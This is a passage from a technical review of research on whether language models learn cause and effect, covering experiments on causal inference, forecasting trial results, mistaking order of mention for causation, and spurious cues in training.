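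They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the same kind of examples. Its F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.37 on Corr2Cause, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell which causal claims follow from a list of correlations.

The networks learned to follow causal links that the text had already stated. Replacing "causes" with "has a one-way road to" in the example above would not change the answer. As in Miller and colleagues' study, the training loss was computed only on the answer, and a preliminary analysis favoured this over next-token prediction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that transformers can learn rules of causal reasoning than that ordinary pretraining teaches those rules.

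*Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (Im, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires the analyst to supply the full causal graph and data on every variable in it. The analyst writes each record as a sequence in which causes precede their effects, then trains an autoregressive model to predict it. In the hospital example, the sequence would be hypertension, treatment, survival.

To estimate the effect of the drug, the analyst has the model generate a hypertension status, writes "drug" after it regardless of the status, and records the predicted probability of survival. Over many repetitions, the average prediction approaches 0.25. If the model also generates the treatment, the survival rate among generated patients who receive the drug is 0.74. The same trained network produces both numbers, and the analyst needs to know the causal graph to tell which one answers the causal question.

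Im and colleagues tried this on scientific papers, estimating how much the word "theorem" in an abstract raises a paper's chance of acceptance. The abstracts were real, but the researchers simulated the decisions so they would know the true effect. Fashionable words in the title, such as "deep" or "neural", were the confounder.

| Strength of confounding | True effect | Simple comparison | Fine-tuned GPT-2 with adjustment |
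|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.041 |
| Medium | 0.059 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| High | 0.028 | 0.160 | 0.025 |

The adjustment made a large difference when confounding was strong, but with little confounding the simple comparison was more accurate. A GPT-2 network without pretraining estimated almost no effect in any condition, so the method also relied on what the model had learned from ordinary text.

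### Ordinary text is messier

In these experiments, the researchers clearly marked the interventions or supplied the causal structure. Ordinary text is less helpful. The online essay *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* argues that a learner can pick up causality from data in which agents receive information, make decisions, act and see the outcomes. This is true of some such data, but an action is not automatically an intervention in Pearl's sense. The physicians in the hospital example act every time they prescribe the drug, yet a record of those prescriptions still gives a survival rate of 0.74.

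Text may also fail to mention that an experiment took place. If the hospital and trial records are unlabeled, the best forecast after "drug" is about 0.50, which is wrong for both.

Authors and editors are also selective about which experiments they report. Suppose 100 teams test a useless drug, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. About five teams will find an effect. If all five publish but only ten of the others do, a third of the published trials will report that the drug works. A model that predicts the literature perfectly will learn this exaggerated success rate. Some interventions described in text never happened. Butkus and Kriegeskorte illustrate their argument with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which eating a cake makes Alice grow.

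*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) reports a problem of this kind in a simulated pricing experiment. The researchers told a language model that it was a customer, stated a product's current price and had the model fill in other details. When they raised the price, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a longer time until the product expired. In an experiment that set the price at random, none of these would change. The model's answers make sense for ordinary shops, where expensive products tend to have expensive rivals, but a demand curve based on them would mix the effect of the price with the effects of whatever usually changes with it.

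### Forecasting experiments that the model has not read about

Butkus (2025), in an online thread, lists as an open question whether the results from the artificial language extend to real language models. Some evidence favours recitation. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) examined two models with public training text, OLMo and BLOOM, and counted how often causal relations appear in that text. The models recognised frequent relations more reliably than rare ones. Recitation would produce this pattern, but a model that learned from evidence would also do better where it had more evidence.

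Experiments with unpublished results provide a better test. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate participants' responses in each condition and calculated the effects from the differences between conditions. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. GPT-4's training data ended before many of the experiments were public, according to a later version by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026).

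Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used a stricter date cutoff and a wider range of interventions. She gave models the plans that economists had registered for their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked the models to predict how large the effects would be. She counted only results that first became public after a model's training data ended, and the models had no web access.

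GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a benchmark that predicted the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for one that always predicted zero. Part of this error comes from chance variation in the trials. Where Vivalt could subtract that part, Astra's error was 0.015, less than half of either benchmark's.

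These forecasts answer interventional questions and are unlikely to be recited from the training data. Vivalt acknowledges that some results may have reached the training data before their public release, but the models did not report recalling any of them. The models may have generalised from reports of similar trials, but that would support the view that a model can learn about causal effects from descriptions of experiments. The forecasts don't establish how much of the models' forecasting ability came from next-token prediction, because current commercial models also go through other kinds of training. A cleaner test would train two models on the same text, with all reports of experiments removed for one of them, and compare their forecasts of new trials.

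Unlike the pricing prompt, the registered plans also described the treatment, the comparison group and usually the random assignment, so the models did not have to infer whether a change came from an experiment. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer plans, although those studies may also differ in other ways.

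## Do language models mistake order for cause?

Unlike the research plans in Vivalt's study, a diary or a news report often leaves readers to infer what caused what. A model can go wrong by assuming that the cause is whichever event the text mentions first, or whichever event happened first. These assumptions give different answers when a text names the effect first, as in "the street is wet because it rained".

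In an early test of order of mention, Hobbhahn and Lieberum gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, short descriptions like "The red ball hit the green ball. The blue ball hit the red ball." They asked which ball started the chain. Putting the collisions out of order lowered accuracy a lot when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only a little when it contained one or five. However, when the examples used one order and the question the other, the largest model's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. The model had apparently learned from the examples both what the question meant and where in the text to find the answer.

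### Fictional events

To make sure that a model could not recite the answers, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, invented 100 events, named event1 to event100, and a hidden causal graph that connected them. They generated 40,000 short texts about these events, most of which they used to fine-tune Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. The texts contained three kinds of statement:

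- temporal, such as "event1 preceded event2"
- spatial, such as a statement that two events happened in different places
- counterfactual, such as whether event2 would still have happened without event1.

None of these texts said that one event caused another. The researchers then compared the model's probabilities for "event1 causes event2", for the reverse claim, and for a statement that there was no causal relation. They scored only the last token, the number of the second event, to avoid penalising longer sentences.

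### Order of mention

In the first experiment, the training texts contained only temporal statements, and the earlier event always came first in the sentence. A second version used the same facts, but the later event always came first, as in "event2 followed event1". The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model chose the true causal claim for pairs in which event1 caused event2.

| Training sentences | Claim worded "event1 causes event2" | Claim worded "event2 is caused by event1" |
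|---|---|---|
| "event1 preceded event2" | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| "event2 followed event1" | 0% | 100% |

After training on "event1 preceded event2", the model preferred "event1 causes event2" to "event2 causes event1". But it also preferred "event1 is caused by event2" to the correct "event2 is caused by event1". The two preferred sentences make opposite causal claims and have only one thing in common, which is that they mention event1 first.

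The model had learned which number tends to follow which. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the causal wording with neutral phrases such as "is related to", the scores were almost the same (98.1 and 0.9 per cent). So the experiment gives no evidence that the model had learned anything about causes, even a mistaken belief.

Larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, failed in the same way. Varying the training sentences helped much more than increasing the model's size. Using the less common order in only 10 per cent of the statements noticeably reduced the model's reliance on position.

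### Order in time

Joshi and colleagues then mixed the two wordings throughout the training texts, so that position no longer showed which event came first. The model now made some correct inferences. When the text stated that event1 preceded event2, the model rejected the claim that event2 caused event1 in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the text stated that two events happened in different places, the model inferred that neither caused the other in 84.5 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

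But the model also tended to conclude that event1 caused event2. This is the post hoc fallacy, from the Latin for "after this, therefore because of this". Given only the options "causes" and "does not cause", the model chose "causes" 71 per cent of the time. With three options, every size of Llama 2 made the inference more often than chance, and the larger models did so more often than the smaller ones.

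These figures probably overstate the error. In every pair that Joshi and colleagues tested, the earlier event did cause the later one in the hidden graph. They counted "causes" as a mistake because a statement about time does not justify it. However, they had built each text from chains of causally linked events, so two events appearing together was some evidence of a link. A more direct test would use pairs in which one event follows the other without any causal connection.

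The same problem affects the fix that Joshi and colleagues tried. They added explicit statements to the training texts, such as "event10 can cause event12" or "event6 does not cause event8", for some pairs but not others. On the remaining pairs, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "causes". Those pairs were all causally linked too, so that answer was false for each of them, yet Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can correct the fallacy. The extra training made the model more cautious, which is reasonable when the order of events is the only evidence, but there is no sign that it learned to distinguish causes from events that merely came earlier.

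The results for counterfactual statements matter most for the view that models can learn causes from descriptions of interventions and their outcomes. If event2 would not have happened without event1, then event1 is a cause of event2. The 7-billion-parameter model drew this conclusion 28.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than it would have by guessing. When the text implied no causal link, the model was right 53.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The larger models were better at recognising that there was no causal link, but not at inferring that there was one.

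Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network did far better with counterfactuals than Llama 2, but its training text included worked answers. Llama 2's fine-tuning data had no examples connecting a counterfactual to a causal claim, so the model could use only whatever connection it had learned from ordinary text.

### Stories told backwards

A model that fails to infer a cause from separate facts may still understand a text that states the cause. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this second ability in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*. They had a language model invent events, arranged the events in a causal chain, and had the model write one sentence for each link. Forward stories put causes before their effects, while reverse stories started with the last link and named the effect before the cause in each sentence. In one reverse story,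 a charity fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, and the wine tasting took place because of an art exhibition.

The researchers produced about 2,500 stories, with chains of 4 to 20 events. The stories remained unambiguous to people despite the reversal. Graduate students who did not know the correct answers reconstructed the exact chain for about 98 per cent of the stories in a sample.

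GPT-4o answered questions such as "Did A cause B?" very accurately for forward stories. It was much less accurate for reverse stories, and its accuracy on them fell further as the chains got longer. Asking the model to reason step by step or adding worked examples to the prompt made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models showed the same weakness. The weakness also appeared in stories about real causal relations, including some assembled from human-written sentences. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) describes a similar drop for some models of that generation, especially when the text only implied the causal relation.

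Yamin and colleagues nearly removed the problem by asking GPT-4o to write out the causal graph of the whole story, then reading the answers off that graph with a simple program. For reverse stories, this was about 50 per cent better than asking the model directly, and as accurate as for forward stories. But the improvement disappeared when they gave the model both the graph and the story and asked it the same questions. GPT-4o could therefore extract the right order from the text, but often did not use it when answering a question about two events.

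Part of the improvement may come from extra information in the prompt for the graph. In the experiments with real causal relations, that prompt included an instruction to arrange all the events in a single chain, so the model only had to sort them. The direct question did not include the information that the events formed a chain.

The chains also make it impossible to tell whether the model inferred causes or only the order of events. In a chain, every earlier event is a direct or indirect cause of every later one, so a model that committed the post hoc fallacy every time would get a perfect score once it had the events in the right order. Yamin and colleagues came closer to testing for the fallacy with stories in which one event had several effects. For example, heavy rain might cause both a power cut and flooded streets, without the power cut causing the flooding. GPT-4o did slightly worse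 on these more complex graphs, and extracting a graph first did not significantly improve its results on the stories about real causal relations.

### Newer models

Yamin and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Thinking, which produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It did about equally well on forward and reverse stories, which suggests that it no longer relied on the order of mention. They interpret its few mistakes on the forward stories as a sign of real reasoning instead of a shortcut, but this is much weaker evidence, since a model can make mistakes for many reasons.

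Some recent models still make this error. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) gave several models 360 stories, each with a list of its events, and asked how every pair of events was related in time. The story could present two events out of chronological order, as in a flashback, and so could the list. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right about 91 or 92 per cent of the time when at most one of them did, but 74 per cent when both did. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar drop, to 71 per cent. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite was right less than 40 per cent of the time when the list was out of order, regardless of the order in the story.

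These percentages cover only answers in a usable format, which came disproportionately from shorter stories. The model calls for the whole study cost about nine dollars, so stronger, more expensive models may well do better. The questions were about time, not causes, but a model that misjudges which event came first will probably misjudge which one could have caused the other.

Results on real arguments are harder to interpret. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda et al., 2025) tested nine models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1, on causes and effects from online debates about climate change. Each model filled in the steps between cause and effect, then answered questions about its own steps in both causal directions, phrased with both "causes" and "is caused by". The paper concludes that the models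 judge more by association than by causal reasoning. However, climate processes contain feedback loops, so a model that accepts a link in both directions is sometimes correct.

### Calculations in the wrong order

If left-to-right prediction causes these errors, a model that does not work from left to right should avoid them. Diffusion language models, for example, start with every token hidden and fill in the text over many passes, using the words on both sides of each gap.

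Han, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *C2DLM*, compared the two types on an artificial calculation. Each problem gives values for two variables, "Zorin" and "Vortex", from which the model must calculate a third, "Stardust". Thirteen fixed equations lead from the inputs to the answer, and most use the results of earlier ones. The problem does not include the equations, so the model must learn them from worked solutions. The researchers fine-tuned models on 2,000 problems with the steps in causal order, in one of seven shuffled orders, or left out, and tested them on 500 new problems.

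| Model | Causal order | Shuffled (average) | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (autoregressive) | 60.6% | 19.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (autoregressive) | 47.6% | 23.4% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (autoregressive) | 22.4% | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 38.6% | 38.3% | 57.6% |

Shuffling the steps hardly affected the diffusion model's accuracy but greatly reduced that of the two larger autoregressive models. Qwen's accuracy was 44.2 per cent when only neighbouring steps were swapped and 0.2 per cent when the steps were fully reversed. But with the steps in causal order, the diffusion model was less accurate than both larger autoregressive models, and it was most accurate when given no steps.

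Han and colleagues attribute the diffusion model's difficulty to training that hides random parts of the text, so that the model often has to work out a cause from its effect and learns more slowly. They report that diffusion models typically need nearly 80 passes through the training data, compared with 4 for autoregressive models. They list only 10 passes for this task, so the diffusion model may also have been undertrained. Penalising attention that went against the causal order raised its accuracy from 38.6 to 50.6 per cent, which was still below its score with no steps.

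The experiment does not establish the paper's claim that the autoregressive models' drop reflects a mismatch between left-to-right prediction and the causal structure of language that more training data alone cannot fix. The researchers did not vary the amount of data in this task, and on their Sudoku puzzles, increasing the training set from 200 to 5,000 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 9 to 81 per cent.

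The drop also has a simpler explanation than confusion about causes. With the steps reversed, an autoregressive model has to write the value of Stardust before writing any of the values that Stardust depends on. It could have learned every equation and still fail, just as a person would if they had to write down the result of a long calculation before working it out.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, found the same contrast without fine-tuning, by asking models to state their answer before their reasoning. This reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by up to 67 per cent, but that of LLaDA by at most 14 per cent. LLaDA first fills in the tokens it is most confident about, wherever they are. On simple sums it settled on the answer after about 10 of its 256 steps. On the hardest sums it took about 203 steps, by which time it had filled in much of the reasoning.

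### Where the errors come from

The experiment with "preceded" and "followed" gives the clearest evidence about order of mention. When Joshi and colleagues changed only the order of names in the text, keeping the network and training objective the same, the model's preferences reversed. Left-to-right prediction therefore has no built-in tendency to treat the first-named event as the cause, though it does seem to make models learn facts in one direction only. Joshi and colleagues compare their result to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

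Whether a model's habit of treating the first-named event as the cause leads to errors depends on how people write. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public collection of text, for 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. When cause and effect appeared close together, the cause came first 61 per cent of the time, so the habit would give the right answer more often than not, but not reliably. In their fine-tuning experiments, far less variety in word order was enough to weaken the habit, so ordinary text should already discourage it somewhat for common relations.

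Fine-tuning on one-sided text can produce the error, but reverse stories misled GPT-4o without any such training. The post hoc fallacy probably doesn't come from fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning texts never mentioned causes. Llama 2 must have learned to associate "preceded" with "causes" earlier, from text by people who often make the same mistake. That would also explain why the larger models committed the fallacy more often, since larger models usually learn the patterns of their training text more thoroughly.

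The comparisons with diffusion models are less informative about causes, because they measure whether a model can calculate in an awkward order. The models also differ in both training data and design. For example, Yu and colleagues' third model, Dream, is a diffusion model, but its developers built it from the weights of an autoregressive one, and answering first reduced its accuracy by 46 per cent on a test of school mathematics. Left-to-right training seems to have a lasting effect even when the model no longer generates text that way. To separate design from data, researchers could train both types of model on the same text, once as people wrote it and once with causes named before effects half the time, and then ask each model about causes in both orders.

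Reverse stories did not mislead GPT-5 Thinking, even though it generates text one token at a time, as GPT-4o does. Left-to-right prediction therefore does not necessarily make a model mistake order for cause. GPT-5 Thinking's long reasoning probably lets it put the events in order before it answers, much as writing out a graph let GPT-4o do.

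## Does training favour causes over spurious cues?

Order of mention is one of many cues that a model can use in place of a cause. When a cause and a spurious cue both predict the next token, a model can lower its loss with either. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model comes to rely early on features that lower the loss quickly, which may leave little error for other features to reduce. The features a model relies on can therefore depend on the course of training as well as on the lowest attainable loss.

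### Correlation crowding-out

Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) argue in *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training* that training can favour causes over spurious cues. They study a minimal causal chain in which the spurious cues are descendants of the outcome, meaning variables further down the chain. A descendant can help predict the outcome if it comes earlier in the input, as "the street is wet" helps a reader predict "rain". They find that when the causes correlate strongly with each other, gradient descent filters out the descendants, leaving a model that relies almost entirely on the causes. They call this correlation crowding-out.

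They describe two linked processes. In "occupation", weights along the dominant causal direction grow rapidly while the others stay small. A direction is a weighted combination of features, and when several causes are strongly correlated, the dominant direction is roughly their sum. In "crowding-out", attention scores shift from the descendants to the causes. The "dominant-coordinate condition" specifies when this happens. For a simplified transformer that meets the condition, they prove that training converges and the resulting model generalises.

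A linear forecaster is simpler than their transformer and shows why correlation among causes matters. Suppose the sum of four causes fully determines an outcome, and the input also includes a noisy effect of that outcome. Every variable has variance 1, all weights start at zero, and training reduces squared error in very small steps.

| | Uncorrelated causes | Causes with pairwise correlation 0.9 |
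|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each cause with the outcome | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Correlation of the effect with the outcome | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Initial growth of the causes' joint contribution | 1.00 | 3.70 |
| Initial growth of the effect's contribution | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Highest weight on the effect during training | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Weight on the effect later, after equal training | 0.18 | 0.04 |

When the causes are uncorrelated, each explains a different part of the outcome, so the effect is the best single predictor and gains substantial weight at first. When the causes are correlated, increasing the weight on any of them improves the forecast in the same way, and together they remove most of the error before the effect gains much weight.

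In this example, the weight on the effect eventually returns to zero in both columns, because the causes fully determine the outcome and the effect adds no information. If the outcome also has some randomness of its own, so that the causes explain only 80 per cent of its variance, the effect carries information about the rest. The best linear forecast then gives the effect a weight of 0.33, however strongly the causes correlate, and the linear forecaster will reach that weight with enough training.

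A transformer might take much longer to find the best predictor for its training data because of softmax. If the score for the causes exceeds the score for the effect by 5, the effect receives only 0.7 per cent of the attention. A small change in the scores then shifts attention about 38 times less than it would if the two shared attention equally. A cue that gets little attention early in training can therefore stay that way for a long time, even if using it would lower the loss. In that case, the model is robust only because training has not yet found the best predictor.

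The condition fails when no causal direction dominates, for example when an outcome has many unrelated causes. The mechanism in the linear example also does not specifically favour causes. If the input contained four copies of the effect, the initial growth of their joint contribution would be 2.56, compared with 1.00 for the uncorrelated causes. Gradient descent favours whichever group of features reinforces itself most, and spurious cues can form such a group, as water, reeds and a boat might in a photograph of a waterbird.

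Zhang and colleagues report the same process in simulations and in real vision and language tasks. They conclude that standard training can produce models that predict from causes alone "under suitable conditions". This leaves open how often ordinary training text meets those conditions.

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that the shortcut takes much less optimisation effort to learn than the cause. If both earn a similar reward in training, the model tends towards a representation that contains the shortcut and no further information about the cause. The two arguments are compatible. In both, the feature the model learns first leaves the other with little to add, but they differ in their assumptions about which feature that is.

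The variety of the training data can affect whether a model learns a shortcut or the general rule first. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that has to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a "trigger" token. If the earlier occurrence is always ten steps back, the model can copy from a fixed position and ignore the trigger. Varying the distance weakens this shortcut and favours the general rule of finding the trigger and copying what followed it, while increasing the number of trigger tokens makes that rule harder to learn.

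### When the cue copies the cause

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a case where the training data barely separate causes from cues. Their paper, *CAT*, short for Causal Attention Tuning, introduces a game in which a model reads eight numbers about a person and predicts whether the person's cancer risk is high or low. The risk is high when

1.2 × smoking + 0.7 × weight − exercise ≥ 7.2

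Three of the other numbers are spurious cues. In the training data, the value for yellow fingers is 1.5 times the value for smoking, clothing size equals weight, and the value for hormones is half the value for exercise, with fractions rounded down. The last two numbers are irrelevant. In the shifted test, all eight vary independently.

A model that used clothing size instead of weight would have the same training loss, so the training examples don't favour weight, though a pretrained model may already have learned that clothing size doesn't cause cancer. A model that relied equally on each cause and its copy would answer roughly 75 to 80 per cent of the shifted test correctly. The table shows the results after training on 1,600 examples with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters.

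| Model | Ordinary training, usual test | Ordinary training, shifted test | Guided attention, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 96.0% | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 95.8% | 82.0% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.0% | 88.3% | 89.3% |

All three models do equally well on the usual test, so their training examples alone can't explain why Llama does so much better than TinyLlama on the shifted test. Llama seems to rely more on the causes than on their copies, probably because of what it learned in pretraining. TinyLlama's score is harder to interpret because only 34 per cent of people have a high risk under the formula. Unless the researchers balanced the answers, a program that always answered "low" would be right 66 per cent of the time.

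In the guided version, another language model marks the words that cause each answer, following examples written by people. Training then adds a penalty whenever the average attention on those words falls below a set fraction of the average attention on the other words. The causal knowledge comes from people, so the improvement does not show that next-token prediction would find the causes by itself.

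The paper's most prominent result is that, with 800 training examples, guided attention raised Llama's accuracy on the shifted test from 64.5 to 90.5 per cent. With 400 examples, accuracy rose only from 86.3 to 89 per cent, and with 1,600 it rose by one percentage point. Han, Zhao and colleagues regard the dip in accuracy without guided attention at 800 examples as a sign that spurious correlations make training unstable. But they used only one random seed, so the dip may be due to chance.

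Guidance helped more in a harder game with 14 variables and answers from 0 to 100. Qwen, this time with all its weights trained, scored 56.6 per cent on the usual test and 25.4 per cent on the shifted one. Guided attention raised the shifted-test score to 55.9 per cent. It also improved scores on ordinary tests of mathematics and reasoning by about 1.6 percentage points on average.

### Sentence patterns as cues

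A cue can also be grammatical. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia. They wrote each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, with its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. They then tested whether the models could still complete the facts when the sentence used another type's sequence.

With the familiar pattern, models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters were right 92 to 94 per cent of the time. With a pattern from another type, their accuracy fell to 42, 51 and 40 per cent respectively, so larger models were no more robust. When the researchers kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their antonyms, accuracy stayed between 90 and 93 per cent. When they filled the pattern with random words, it was at most 24 per cent. Accuracy therefore depended on more than the pattern,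 but it depended little on whether the sentence kept its meaning.

The training sentences may have encouraged the model to rely on sentence patterns. To avoid giving hints, Shaib and colleagues worded every fact as a neutral association between two things. But "has an association with" does not specify whether to give a novelist's birthplace, language or occupation. For a subject with several recorded facts, the sentence pattern was the best available evidence of which one to give. A model that relied on it was solving the training task correctly, even though people would not use grammar this way.

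The researchers also looked for the problem in models they had not fine-tuned. When they used synonyms to reword instructions for classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85 per cent with a pattern associated with that task and 48 per cent with patterns from elsewhere. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell from 61 to 46 per cent. The much larger Llama-4-Maverick's score fell only from 84 to 81 per cent on the second test, so the effect varies considerably between models and tasks.

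### Surnames and confident errors

In the smoking game, the cue was about as easy to use as the cause, but a cue can also be much easier. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses invented profiles of 20,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. Models trained on these profiles could learn each person's facts individually or learn one rule per surname.

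The more strongly surname predicts an attribute, the less a model gains from learning that attribute for each individual. Suppose there are 100 possible employers. If surnames reveal nothing, remembering a person's employer lowers the log loss on that fact by 4.6. If ρ is 0.9, guessing from the surname already lowers the average loss to 0.78, so remembering the employer can lower it by only another 0.78. The surname rule therefore removes five sixths of the incentive to learn the person's actual employer, which favours the cue.

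The researchers trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to answer "I don't know" about people who did not appear in the training data. As ρ increased, the models answered fewer questions correctly about people in the training data, and answered "I don't know" less often about people who were not in it. Larger models did no better. The drop in correct answers doesn't necessarily mean that the models had forgotten the facts, because a model that can't tell the two groups apart may also answer "I don't know" about someone in the training data.

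Methods for detecting false answers from a model's confidence or internal activations also became less reliable as ρ increased. We should expect this for confidence. With ρ at 0.9, a guess based on a stranger's surname is right about 90 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated model would be 90 per cent confident in every such guess, including the one in ten that is wrong.

Wang, Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models on short factual questions. They measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was greater, the models rated their own confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently. That alone is weak evidence of a spurious correlation, because true answers also tend to share articles with their questions. The researchers found stronger evidence in the two smaller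 models, where methods for detecting false answers became worse at separating them from true ones as the overlap increased.

### Questions designed to defeat matching

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) designed *CausalFlip* to penalise models that answer by matching a question to similar ones from training. Each pair of questions involves the same three events but has opposite answers. For example, one question is whether increased umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the other is whether the monsoon causes both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question will be wrong.

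The benchmark also includes event triples for which the same question templates have the opposite answers, so a model can't answer from the template alone. It has three parts. In the confounder part, as in the monsoon example, one event causes the other two. In the chain part, one event affects another only through a third. In the collider part, two events independently cause the third.

They compared the original Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters against three fine-tuned versions. The first was trained only on the answers. The second learned to write out causal reasoning before the answer. The third started the same way, but to make the model internalise the reasoning, its training gradually stopped counting errors in the reasoning, beginning with the earliest words.

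| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Internalised reasoning | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang, Zhu and Li attribute the low scores of the first two models to reliance on semantic correlations. But a model that consistently copied the answer of the matching training question would score close to zero, far below their scores. Training on answers changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in every part, so the model seems to have learned very little from it, whether causal or spurious.

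Training on reasoning clearly helped. In the confounder part, one of the training explanations begins by stating that there is no directed causal path between two events, which nearly settles the answer. The model therefore has to determine the causal structure before it writes the first few words. The improvement probably came from the information in the explanations rather than from extended reasoning. Unlike a bare "yes" or "no", the explanations show which property of the events determines the answer.

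To test robustness, the researchers added the same irrelevant text before the reasoning in every training example. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points with written reasoning and by 9.2 with internalised reasoning. They take the smaller drop as evidence that internalised reasoning depends less on the surface of the text.

The training procedure suggests a simpler explanation. The internalised version stops counting errors starting with the earliest words, which in this test were the irrelevant text. The model trained this way soon no longer had to learn to reproduce that text, while the model trained on written reasoning still did. It is also unclear how much reasoning was internalised, because the reasoning stayed in the input when the model predicted the answer during training, and the model still wrote out reasoning before answering at test time.

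### Measuring the strength of a feature

In the smoking game, it would be useful to know beforehand which of two features a model will learn when the training data support both equally. Researchers have measured this by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B to separate two classes of text that differ in two ways. For example, one class might be code with Spanish text and the other English prose. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and English code then shows which difference it learned, which in this case was the language.

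They repeated this for 1,326 combinations of 37 features and gave each feature a strength score. The difference between two scores predicts how strongly the classifier will favour one feature over the other. Scores of 5 and 2, for instance, predict average log-odds of 3 in favour of the stronger feature, or about 20 to 1. For pairs not used to calculate the scores, they correctly predicted the favoured feature 92 per cent of the time for fine-tuned models and 97 per cent for linear decoders trained on the model's activations.

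The language of a text and its use of "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers, were among the strongest features, and whether it contained a lie was among the weakest. The stronger features tended to be visible throughout a passage, while spotting a lie requires comparing a claim with the facts. For linear decoders, a feature's strength correlated closely with how much it changed the model's average activations. The correlation was weaker for fine-tuning, and the two methods often ranked features differently, so strength depends on the model, the feature and the training method together.

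Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned classifier rely on it more, even though the training examples still supported both features equally, but had almost no effect on the linear decoders. Wording may also explain Llama's advantage in the smoking game, since a pretrained model can use words like "smoking" and "clothing size" to infer which numbers matter. All these classifiers predict a label from the text. Choosing the label under which the whole text is most probable creates different incentives.

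### Why the results differ

The setups in the four language-model studies differ from each other and from Zhang and colleagues' causal chain in several ways that affect what a model learns.

| Study | Cause or intended evidence | Competing cue | Training examples that separate them | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han, Zhao and colleagues | Three independent numbers | A copy or near-copy of each | Almost none | 1.1 to 8 billion |
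| Shaib and colleagues | The meaning of the sentence | One grammatical pattern per type of fact | None | 1 to 13 billion |
| Wang, Dong and colleagues | A separate fact for each person | One rule per surname | About 1 − ρ of the facts | 0.1 to 1 billion |
| Wang, Zhu and Li | The causal structure of three events | Similarity to a training question | The paired questions appear only in the test | 3 billion |

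Training cases in which the cue and the cause disagree probably matter most. Suppose a cause determines a yes-or-no outcome, and a cue agrees with it in 90 per cent of training cases. Predicting from the cause instead of the cue then lowers the average log loss by 0.33. The reduction is only 0.06 if they agree in 99 per cent of cases, and zero if they always agree. In the studies by Han, Zhao and colleagues and by Shaib and colleagues, they always or almost always agree. These studies therefore show what models learn when using the cause would lower the loss little or not at all, which is compatible with gradient descent favouring causes when using them would lower the loss more.

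The surname experiment does contain counterexamples, and the ease of learning the cue explains its result better. One surname rule covers many people, whereas the model has to memorise the actual facts separately for each person. Those facts also share no direction that could grow quickly, so the experiment lacks the strong correlation among causes that crowding-out requires.

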